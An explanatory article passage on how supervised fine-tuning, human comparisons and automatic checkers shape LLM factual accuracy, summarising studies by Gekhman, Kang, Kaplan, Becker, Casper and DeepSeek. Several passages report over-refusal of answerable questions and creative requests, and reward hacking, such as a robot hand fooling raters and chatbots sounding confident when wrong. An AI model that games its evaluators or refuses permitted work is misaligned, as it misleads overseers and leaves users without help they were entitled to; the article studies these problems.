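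| Unknown | Never right | Where is Benedict? (Hubbard County) | 36% |

The researchers built training sets of equal size that contained only correct answers but had different shares of Unknown questions. They then tested the fine-tuned models on new questions, which the models could answer only from what they had learned in pretraining.

The models learned the Unknown answers much more slowly than the rest. Accuracy on new questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when a model had learned most of the known examples but only a small share of the Unknown ones. Accuracy then fell as the model learned the remaining Unknown answers. After 50 passes, it could reproduce every answer in the training set. When half the training set was Unknown, accuracy on new questions was 43.0% at the best stopping point and 38.8% at the end.

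Gekhman and colleagues summarised the pattern with a regression. Let $k$ be the number of known examples that the model has learned so far, $u$ the number of Unknown ones, and $n$ the size of the training set. Then

$$\text{accuracy} \approx 36.9 + 7.3\,\frac{k}{n} - 8.3\,\frac{u}{n}$$

This accounts for 86% of the variation across all the training runs. Learning a Known example helped about as much as learning an Unknown one hurt. If half of the training set is Unknown, learning all the Unknown examples lowers accuracy by about four percentage points.

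The formula includes only examples that the model has learned, which explains why early stopping removed most of the harm. When training stopped at the peak, deleting the Unknown examples beforehand barely changed accuracy, because the model had learned few of them by then. The model probably learned the known examples faster because they all require the same change, as the correct state capitals did.

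Early stopping is harder to rely on in practice. Gekhman and colleagues warn that a real dataset mixes many tasks, and the best stopping point may differ for each. The ratings that led OpenAI to keep training InstructGPT may not have reflected a slow loss of obscure facts.

### What the model loses and gains

The researchers also trained separate models on one category at a time. These are the percentages of new questions that each model answered correctly:

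| Training questions | All questions, best stopping point | All questions, after 50 passes | HighlyKnown questions, after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.4% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% | 97.5% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% | 73.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 55.8% |

The bottom row shows the most striking result. After learning entirely correct but unfamiliar answers, the model got nearly half of the HighlyKnown questions wrong, although the base model had answered all of them correctly every time. Its accuracy on new Unknown questions rose only from 0.6% to 3.2%, since memorising where one town is gives a model very little help in locating another.

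Learning Unknown examples also lowered accuracy on seven kinds of question that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training, though by less (a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3). For example, training on the locations of unfamiliar places could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. The researchers took this as support for Schulman's explanation that the model had learned to produce answers without a basis in its own knowledge.

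The study was limited to one model and answers of a few words, and it left out the other kinds of task that a chatbot's training data would include. Its findings have still influenced practice. Gekhman and colleagues note that Meta's developers tried to keep Llama 3's fine-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### How a model answers when it has no idea

If a model must say something about a subject it never learned, what will it say? Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, propose that it falls back on the answers it saw for other unfamiliar questions during fine-tuning. It can't learn each of those answers properly, but it can lower its total loss on them by making the same "blind guess" every time:

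$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{i \in \text{unfamiliar}} L(P, y_i)$$

Here $y_i$ is the trainer's answer to unfamiliar question $i$, and $P$ is a single distribution over answers that does not depend on the question. In SFT, the best $P$ is the mix of answers that trainers gave to unfamiliar questions.

To test this, the researchers fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 2 7B on different sets of multiple-choice questions with options A to D. In one set, the correct answers were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but for unfamiliar ones half were B and half were C. Both models did well on new questions about familiar subjects. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities drifted towards 25% for each letter, and the second's towards 50% for B and 50% for C, whatever the right answer was.

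Developers can train a model to admit ignorance instead of guessing when a question is unfamiliar. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned models on trivia questions, replacing the answers to questions unfamiliar to the model with "I don't know". As new questions became less familiar, these models declined to answer more often, while models trained on the true answers gave more wrong answers. Results were similar with another base model, Mistral 7B.

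Gekhman and colleagues tried the same replacement on their half-Unknown training set:

| Outcome on new questions, best stopping point | True answers in training | "I don't know" for Unknown facts |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 43% | 36% |
| Wrong | 57% | 22% |
| Declined | 0% | 41% |

(The paper reports that the model answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right, which gives the figures in the right-hand column.) Wrong answers fell by more than half, but right answers also fell by about seven percentage points. The model's accuracy on the questions it answered was also unchanged after 50 passes, so early stopping mattered much less.

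### Guessing or forgetting?

In Schulman's account, the model learns a behaviour, which is to answer whether or not it knows. The loss of HighlyKnown facts suggests something else is happening, because a model that had only learned to answer too readily should still get those facts right. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that learning new facts damages the model's knowledge of old ones.

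The researchers trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't, then tested it on other facts it already knew before training. It learned about 95% of the unknown facts, so the readers who said full fine-tuning can add knowledge were right. But its accuracy on the test facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two through the training data, then fell to 78%. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

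To find the cause, they taught the model invented places, each paired with a real country. Some places had names that combined real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". With a million invented places, accuracy on real locations fell by up to 39 percentage points when the model learned the realistic names, and by at most four when it learned the identifiers. In both cases the model learned every new fact. If the cause were a general habit of answering without knowledge, or a lack of capacity, accuracy should have fallen by similar amounts with both sets.

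The researchers then made the names realistic to different degrees and measured how similar the base model's internal numbers for them were to those for real cities. With 10,000 places of each kind, the damage rose with the similarity:

| Invented name | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Realistic name with two parts replaced by random ones | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
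| Realistic name with one part replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic name | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model as a memory that links subjects to answers. Let $k_j$ be the internal numbers for the new subject $j$, and $k_h$ those for an old subject $h$. Let $u_y$ be the direction in the model's output that corresponds to answer $y$, $a$ the new subject's answer, and $\bar{u}$ the average direction of the answers the model currently predicts for $j$. One training step of size $\eta$ on the new fact changes the score of $y$ for the old subject by about

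$$\eta\, \langle u_y, u_a - \bar{u} \rangle \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle$$

The angle brackets measure how much two sets of numbers point in the same direction. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece also raises the score of "Greece" for Milan, because Bergadena and Milan have similar internal numbers. Learning the same thing about the random identifier raises the score of "Greece" just as strongly for the identifier, but has little effect on Milan because their internal numbers hardly overlap. One training step changes little, but the effects of thousands can add up until "Greece" scores higher than "Italy" for Milan.

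This is good evidence that forgetting happens, but it doesn't show that Schulman was wrong. The base model reliably answered all the test questions, and a habit of answering confidently does no harm on those. The habit matters on questions whose answers the model never learned, which is where Kang and colleagues found it. Both mechanisms are probably at work, with the habit causing a model to invent answers it never learned and forgetting causing it to get questions wrong that it used to answer correctly.

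### Which unfamiliar facts do the most damage

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* that how the new facts are distributed also matters. They invented people, each with a birth year, death year, university and major, and taught the model about some of them before fine-tuning to control what it knew. When all the fine-tuning examples about one attribute, such as the major, were new to the model, its accuracy on known facts of that kind fell by more than half. Its accuracy on other kinds of known facts fell less.

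A small amount of new material could cause this damage if it was the only material of its kind. Mixing in known facts about the same attribute kept the damage low until the new facts dominated. This suggests that if a developer hires a specialist to write only about things the model has never encountered, the risk is larger than the specialist's small share of the dataset would imply.

The researchers usually trained the model for only three passes, so the damage doesn't require 50. They traced part of it to the model's attention, a measure of how strongly each earlier word influences the next one. Training on new facts reduced the influence of the person's name on the answer and increased that of the surrounding words. Adding a small number of known facts near the end of training restored much of the name's influence and repaired much of the harm.

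### Keeping old facts while learning new ones

Kaplan and colleagues tested two remedies that don't require changing the demonstrations. A language model's layers contain attention parts, which move information between words, and feed-forward parts, which process each word's information separately. In one remedy, the researchers adjusted only the attention parts. The model learned to answer questions in the right format but learned only 1% of the new facts, and its accuracy on old facts stayed at 93%. This suits developers who want SFT to teach only style.

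The other remedy, self-distillation, still lets the model learn new facts. The researchers trained the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then continued training on all the facts, adding a penalty to the loss whenever the model's probabilities moved away from the copy's. The model learned almost as many new facts as before, but its accuracy on old ones fell by only about two percentage points instead of fifteen.

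Both methods also worked on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a public set of general instructions and answers. Ordinary SFT left the model 2.6 points less accurate on facts than the base model, while self-distillation left it 3.1 points more accurate, with slightly better ratings for its answers overall. Both methods protect what the model knows, but neither teaches it to admit when it doesn't know something, so it can still guess.

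### Removing what the model doesn't know

Developers can instead change the demonstrations to fit the model. Lin, Gao and colleagues had found that human-written answers with unfamiliar facts made models less factual, and proposed FLAME, which replaces those answers with the base model's own. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, compare this with several other methods, including a new one called Recall Rewrite. It keeps the trainer's answer but removes the claims that the base model can't recall:

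1. A stronger language model breaks the trainer's answer into separate claims and picks out those that depend on factual knowledge. An opinion or a piece of general reasoning stays in.
2. For each factual claim, the stronger model writes five different questions that should bring it out.
3. The base model answers each question twice, without seeing the trainer's answer.
4. The stronger model judges whether each reply supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither.
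5. The claim counts as known if at least two of the five questions produce a supporting reply and no more than two produce a contradicting one.
6. The stronger model rewrites the trainer's answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains to answer the prompt, it writes a refusal.

The researchers applied this to 3,468 demonstrations from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the result. About 79% of the factual claims counted as known. They then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

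| Demonstrations used for SFT | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 4 | 5,061 | 36.0% |
| The base model's own answers (FLAME) | 6 | 5,066 | 34.0% |
| Its own answers, after a check against Wikipedia | 6 | 3,663 | 42.3% |
| Original answers without claims the model found improbable | 3 | 5,043 | 45.1% |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | 56.2% |

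Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 36.0% to 56.2%, but the model refused half of the requests and produced only about half as many supported claims. These figures imply that unsupported claims fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. Each biography the model wrote still contained about ten supported claims, but only eight unsupported ones instead of eighteen. That comparison overstates the method's benefit, because most of the people the model refused to write about were those about whom the ordinary model invented claims, so the gain comes largely from refusals.

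Whether that is a good trade-off depends on the user. A user who needs a reliable answer may prefer a refusal to a biography that is two thirds invented. The fourth method in the table, an earlier one, removes claims to which the model assigns a low probability. It reduced unsupported claims by roughly a third while keeping almost all the supported ones, so developers who dislike refusals may prefer it.

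On a broader test about 500 people, places and other subjects, the differences were smaller. Recall Rewrite raised the share of supported claims from 76.6% to 84.2% and the number of refusals from two to 55. With a second model, OLMo 3 7B, it raised the share of supported claims on biographies from 37.3% to 47.3% and the number of refusals from three to 120.

Removing claims also shortens answers and adds refusals, so Becker and colleagues ran a further test to see whether the known claims themselves made the difference. They kept the prompts and the number of refusals in the training data fixed and changed only the share of the factual claims that were known:

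| Known share of factual claims in training | Refusals | Supported claims | Share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three training sets contained 302 refusals, yet only the first model refused often. When the other demonstrations include unknown claims, the refusals apparently no longer teach the model to decline when it doesn't know the answer. Results at 50% and 0% were almost the same, so cleaning up half of a dataset may achieve very little. That comparison is less exact because the answers in the last set contained fewer claims on average.

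The method also takes many calls to a stronger model for every demonstration, and that model may introduce its own errors. The method's results don't settle how much SFT can achieve, since Alibaba's finished Qwen 3 chatbot refused about as often on the biographies (243 times) and still produced 6,100 supported claims. Its training used far more data and additional stages, so the two aren't directly comparable.

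### When the model knows more than the trainer

Researchers have paid much less attention to the opposite mismatch, in which the trainer knows less than the model. None of the experiments described here used such trainers and recorded what the model then withheld, but a few results show what to expect.

The most direct evidence comes from a trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues. In one version, they gave "I don't know" as the answer to a random set of questions instead of to the same number of questions unfamiliar to the model. The resulting model declined to answer about as often on subjects it knew as on those it didn't. Real trainers fall somewhere between the two versions. The web often covers poorly what people find obscure, so trainers' ignorance should partly match the model's. Where it doesn't, trainers who honestly answer "I don't know" teach the model to withhold good answers.

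Trainers with limited knowledge may also write mainly about common facts, which can make a model worse at recalling less familiar ones even if the trainers never write "I don't know". In Gekhman and colleagues' experiment, the model trained only on HighlyKnown facts answered 60% of new MaybeKnown questions correctly, compared with 70% for the model trained on MaybeKnown facts. Both did equally well on HighlyKnown questions. A model trained only on easy questions seems to get less practice at retrieving facts it recalls unreliably. The researchers chose questions by how reliably the model could already answer them, but a dataset written by people with only general knowledge could have the same effect. The best demonstrations for teaching a model to use its knowledge may therefore involve facts it can recall sometimes but not always.

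Finished models can be too cautious as well. In 2022 OpenAI reported that training ChatGPT to be more careful made it decline questions it could answer correctly. ChatGPT could also respond that it didn't know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question slightly, so a refusal didn't prove that the model lacked the information.

InstructGPT's SFT models showed a similar pattern. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models six worked examples and told them to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain. The largest SFT-only model was truthful on 85% of TruthfulQA's questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. One version with RL reached 94% and 59%. Both started from GPT-3, and RL on customers' prompts is unlikely to have taught the second model the relevant facts, so the SFT model probably withheld many answers it could have given.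 Nobody has shown that its trainers' ignorance was the reason.

Recall Rewrite can cause the same problem, even though it bases refusals on the model's own knowledge. Becker and colleagues tested their models on equal numbers of ordinary questions and questions about things that don't exist. In one set, Recall Rewrite raised the model's refusal rate on questions about nonexistent things from 51% to 79%, but 37% of all its refusals were to answerable questions. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, and most of those 30 were requests for creative writing, which needed little factual knowledge.

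## What changes when people or programs judge answers instead of writing them

A trainer who can't write a good answer may still recognise one. Partly for this reason, developers no longer rely only on example answers written by people. They also train models on other models' answers, use programs to check whether answers are right, or have people compare the model's own answers. The trainer's ability to write then matters much less. But training still depends on somebody or something telling good answers from bad ones, and on a model that produces a good answer at least occasionally.

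### Llama 2 and the move to comparisons

Touvron, Martin and colleagues recount in *LLAMA 2* (2023) that many of the researchers behind Meta's Llama 2 models, released in July 2023, began the project preferring demonstrations to RL, which had a reputation for instability. A demonstration also carries more information than a comparison, because the model can learn something about what to write from every token.

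Meta started with public collections of instructions and answers, but many of them lacked variety or quality. Results improved notably when it set aside millions of these examples and used a smaller number written by its own contractors. For each example, a trainer wrote both a prompt, such as a request for a poem about the first ten chemical elements, and the answer. The quality of the resulting models differed markedly depending on which supplier's trainers had written the examples. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 examples.

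The researchers then compared the trainers' answers with the fine-tuned model's on 180 examples. To their surprise, the model's answers were often just as good. The researchers don't say how often, and 180 is a small sample, but the result is roughly what one would expect, since a model that copies its trainers well ends up about as good as the average trainer. More demonstrations of the same quality would then add little, so Meta put more of its trainers' time into comparisons.

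For a comparison, a trainer wrote a prompt, read two answers from different versions of the model, and chose the better one. The trainer also said how much better it was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta collected about 1.4 million of these judgements, more than 50 for every demonstration, and used them to train reward models. If $r(x, y)$ is the score that a reward model gives to answer $y$, $y_c$ is the answer the trainer chose and $y_r$ the one they rejected, the basic loss is

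$$-\log \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r))}}$$

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers get equal scores and 0.13 when the chosen one scores two points higher. The formula doesn't require the trainer to know how to write either answer.

Meta used the reward models mainly through *rejection sampling*. The chatbot wrote several answers to each prompt, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the answer a reward model scored highest, as if a trainer had written it. Later versions added a more conventional form of RL. On new comparisons of helpfulness, the reward model's choice matched the trainers' 81% of the time when they had called one answer significantly better, but only 55% when they saw almost no difference.

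Touvron and colleagues think this approach succeeds partly because people are more consistent when comparing answers than when writing them. Even good trainers' writing varies a lot, and a model that copies it also learns from their worst work. They add that the model's performance is "capped by the writing abilities of the most skilled annotators". When trainers compare answers instead, the reward model quickly learns to give bad ones low scores. The chatbot can also write something no trainer would have thought of, and trainers can still see that it is better, much as people who can't paint can judge a painting.

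This is plausible, but the paper presents part of it as a hypothesis. To support the idea that RL makes chatbots better writers than their trainers, it cites the study by Gilardi and colleagues, which found that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers at labelling texts, not at writing them.

### Why a judge can teach more than a writer

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. Many people couldn't solve the equation $x^3 + x = 30$, but anyone who can multiply can confirm that 3 is a solution. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) write in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that training on human judgements mainly exploits this relative ease of identifying good behaviour.

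A simple calculation shows how much difference it can make. Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability $p$. It writes two answers, and a trainer picks one. If exactly one is right, the trainer picks it with probability $a$. The chosen answer is then right with probability $p^2 + 2p(1-p)a$, so if the model learns to reproduce the chosen answers, its accuracy changes by

$$p(1-p)(2a-1)$$

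Starting from a model that is right 40% of the time, three rounds of this give:

| How often the judge picks the right answer | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 54% | 69% | 82% |
| 60% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 55% |
| 50% | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 40% | 40% | 35% | 31% | 26% |

If the trainer in the top row could write the right answer only 30% of the time, a model that copied their demonstrations perfectly would also be right 30% of the time. By judging answers instead, the same trainer raises the model's accuracy to 82% in three rounds, and higher if they continue.

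The formula also shows when judging doesn't help. If $p$ is zero, the model never writes a right answer for the trainer to choose, so its accuracy stays at zero however good the trainer's judgement is. If $a$ is 50%, the trainer is guessing. Someone who has never heard of a county, for example, probably can't choose its seat from two towns any better than they could name it. If $a$ is below 50%, each round makes the model worse. Trainers who believe that coughing stops heart attacks will keep choosing that answer until the model no longer gives the true one. Comparisons can therefore overcome careless mistakes and a lack of writing skill, but not a shared misconception.

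### Where human judges fail

Judging a long answer can take almost as much knowledge as writing it. Casper and colleagues cite an experiment in which people who had unlimited time to find errors in a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical ones. Other research found that people overlooked security flaws that coding assistants had introduced, and the contractors in the CriticGPT experiment overlooked planted bugs.

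Some of these failures are easier to fix than others. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from haste or inattention as tractable, since a developer can pay for more time and more careful people. Paying per example makes such mistakes more likely because it rewards cutting corners. They class the difficulty of evaluating hard tasks as fundamental, meaning that fully solving it would require a different training method.

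A model that learns from people's approval can also learn to exploit what they fail to notice. In one experiment, people watched a simulated robot hand on a flat screen and rewarded it for grasping an object. The hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked like grasping from that angle. The chatbot equivalent is an answer that only sounds right. Casper and colleagues note that chatbots trained on human judgements can sound confident when they are wrong, and that this can earn them better ratings. A trainer who writes a demonstration may get a fact wrong by accident, but training on approval pushes the model towards errors that trainers don't notice.

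Experts have similar problems when nobody knows the right answer. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton tested how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field. Each proposal went to four of them, who scored it from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

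Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. If one proposal in each pair really was better and the researchers made independent mistakes, each would have been right about 62% of the time. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the text.

Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. But when a researcher expressed strong confidence in their revised scores, others agreed with them 68% of the time. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs on which a confident researcher had seen a difference of at least two points, and estimated agreement on these at 77%. This shows that experts can agree on clear cases, but it is weak evidence about the close calls that Baig and colleagues removed. Nobody carried out the proposed research to see which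 ideas worked, so these figures don't show how accurate the experts' judgments were.

A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the experts had only about ten minutes per proposal. The paper's schedule supports this, with 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for every 15 proposals. More time might have improved their judgements, but trainers who compare answers for a living also work quickly, so the result may be a fair guide to what developers would get in practice.

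Replacing the experts with a model didn't help. The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most models did no better than chance. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points.

### Demonstrations written by other models

Developers can also have a chatbot write the demonstrations instead of people. In early 2023, this looked like a cheap way to catch up with ChatGPT. Several groups fine-tuned open models on answers from OpenAI's chatbots to make models such as Alpaca and Vicuna. Touvron and colleagues considered these models promising but not yet as good as the commercial chatbots.

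*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), by Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, gave a reason. They fine-tuned models with up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, and crowd workers rated the results as competitive with ChatGPT. But automatic tests showed that on tasks the demonstrations didn't cover well, the models had closed little or none of the gap between their base models and ChatGPT. They had learned its style but not its factual accuracy, and the crowd workers hadn't noticed. Better demonstrations therefore set a higher standard without giving the models the knowledge to meet it. The researchers concluded that developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation.

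Those findings concern small student models and the datasets of 2023. Since then, base models have improved and demonstrations have become much more extensive, often including a long chain of reasoning before the answer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, the reasoning model R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained an early version, had it write many answers, selected good ones, and fine-tuned on them. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* reports about 800,000 synthesised samples, roughly 30 times the number of demonstrations used for Llama 2. DeepSeek also trained several smaller models on R1's reasoning, and they outperformed the ordinary chatbot versions of the same models.

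The selection matters because it can make the demonstrations more accurate than the model that wrote them. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time, and a filter keeps 90% of its right answers but only 10% of its wrong ones. The share of right answers among those that remain is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.1} \approx 93\%$$

A model that perfectly copied the filtered answers would do much better than the teacher on questions like these. But the hardest questions drop out of the data because the teacher never wrote a right answer for the filter to keep. A filter that checks only the final answer would also have passed the flawed solutions in Chandra and colleagues' sample that happened to reach the right total. Model-written demonstrations are therefore limited by both what the teacher can produce and what the filter can recognise.

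Models have also taken over some of the judging. To train the reward model for R1's helpfulness, DeepSeek had its V3 chatbot compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs in which the two answers' average scores clearly differed. Repeating the comparison in random order reduces the effects of answer order and random variation, but if V3 learned something false, it will probably make the same mistake all four times.

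Alibaba trained Qwen3 in a similar way to R1, according to Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026). Its developers started with long worked examples of reasoning, then used RL on tasks with checkable answers, and then broadened the training. Verma also cites the Qwen team's report of a variation called on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and a stronger model corrects its word choices. The student reached a top-level maths score with about a tenth of the computation that RL needed. Like DAgger, this method teaches the student what to do in situations it gets into itself. The student still learns from the teacher's preferences, so a developer has to check first that the teacher is good at the task.

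### Answers that a program can check

A program can check the answers to some questions without a person or model judging them. It can compare the solution to a maths problem with a known answer or run code against a set of tests, and a proof checker can verify each step of a formal mathematical proof. Developers can then use the outcome of the check as the reward in RL.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a companion to R1, shows how this works. Guo and colleagues deliberately omitted SFT because they suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. They started with DeepSeek-V3-Base and repeated the following steps:

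1. The model receives a maths, coding or logic problem, with an instruction to reason first and then give a final answer.
2. It writes 16 separate attempts.
3. A program gives each attempt a reward for a correct answer, and another for following the required format.
4. The computer compares each attempt with the other 15 and adjusts the weights, making the better ones more probable and the worse ones less so.

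Write $r_i$ for the reward of attempt $i$. The comparison in the last step uses

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{standard deviation}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the sixteen attempts are right and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right attempt then has an $A_i$ of 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so the model can use any method that leads to the right answer.

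DeepSeek ran 10,400 training steps with 32 problems in each, and the model made about 5.3 million attempts in total. Guo and colleagues tracked its progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. The model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, far above the average human competitor's. It reached 86.7% when the researchers took the most common answer from several attempts. The same kind of vote can cancel out trainers' independent mistakes.

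The model's answers also grew longer. It increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, although nobody had shown it examples of this during fine-tuning. Its pretraining data presumably included people correcting themselves, so it was still drawing on human knowledge. People also supplied the problems, the reference answers and the tests. But a reference answer to a competition problem is a single number, and whoever supplies it doesn't have to explain how to find it.

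The method soon spread. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) quotes a researcher who called R1 "quite influential" on other work that year.

It is less clear how much RL adds to what the base model can already do. In Verma's experiments with small models, RL raised accuracy on the first attempt by about two percentage points, but the share of problems the model solved at least once in 64 attempts fell by about three. RL had made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. Verma used at most a handful of processors, so this may not hold for the largest training runs. Guo and colleagues agree that the base model supplies much of the potential, and think that hard problems, a reliable checker and enough computation bring it out.

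AI has since proved mathematical results that no trainer could have demonstrated, because nobody knew a proof. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model had already helped solve long-open problems, but credits work on pretraining, RL and alignment together, so how much automatic checks contributed is unknown.

### When the checker is missing or wrong

Many requests have answers that a program can't check, such as whether a story is moving or a piece of advice is wise. For these, Guo and colleagues, who developed R1, went back to reward models. They found that a model can learn to get high scores from a reward model without giving better answers, a problem known as *reward hacking*. They therefore used reward models only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final stage of RL.

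A program is harder to fool than a reward model, but it can check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score stayed at 0.50 even as the share of answers that exactly matched the right one fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. Tests for code have the same weakness if they leave out an important case, since code that fails only in that case will pass.

Reference answers can also be wrong, and audits have found many errors in difficult question sets. SFT on a wrong demonstration always raises the probability of that answer, however unlikely the model was to give it, whereas a checker's wrong reference answer affects training only if the model gives the same answer. If none of the 16 attempts matches it, they are all marked wrong, every $A_i$ is zero, and the correctness reward does not change the model. This wastes computation but does no direct damage. The danger is greater with multiple-choice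 questions, where the model will often choose the option wrongly marked correct by chance, and with common mistakes, which the model may already tend to make.

### What supervised fine-tuning is still for

In RL, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all get the same score, which is also why most developers still begin with SFT. In Verma's first RL run, the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model couldn't yet produce an acceptable attempt at the task. Later, a model that was supposed to use a search engine wrote such badly formed queries that every attempt failed in the same way. After a short round of SFT on a few hundred good examples, some attempts succeeded and others failed, so RL could begin to work with the same reward function as before.

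R1-Zero could do without this step because its base model was already right some of the time. If every problem were equally hard and each attempt had a 15.6% chance of being right, about 93% of groups of 16 attempts would contain at least one right answer. For a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts, the figure is 1.6%, so nearly all of the computation would be wasted. Even mediocre demonstrations can fix this if they make right answers common enough for the checker to find, and RL can then improve on them.

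SFT also takes much less computation and is more stable than RL, which has to generate complete answers before the model can learn anything. Verma therefore recommends using SFT for whatever it can teach, such as the format of a tool call, and RL for decisions that examples don't teach well. In Verma's own experience, a model trained with SFT on examples in which people searched again when the results were poor wrote convincing queries but still stopped after one search.

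DeepSeek's results show a similar division of labour. R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese, so DeepSeek trained R1 with two rounds of SFT as well as RL. These are the scores of R1-Zero and of R1 after each stage:

| Model | Latest training | Competition maths | Following instructions | Quality of general answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
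| R1, stage 1 | SFT on thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | RL, mainly on reasoning | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | SFT on reasoning and other tasks | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| R1, finished | RL with checks and reward models | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

After SFT alone, R1 was much better than R1-Zero at following instructions but clearly worse at maths. The RL stage that followed made up most of the difference in maths and barely changed instruction following. R1-Zero kept a small lead over the finished R1 on graduate-level science questions (75.8% to 71.5%) and a larger one on a Chinese maths olympiad (88.1% to 78.8%). This fits the suspicion that demonstrations can restrict how a model reasons, though R1's training also differed in other ways, including a reward for keeping to one language.

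Models write most of the demonstrations in these later stages, but people still write some. For tasks where Guo and colleagues couldn't get a reliable reward, they used human annotation to create SFT data and ran RL for only a few hundred steps. On such tasks, a trainer's ignorance or misconception can still pass directly into the model.
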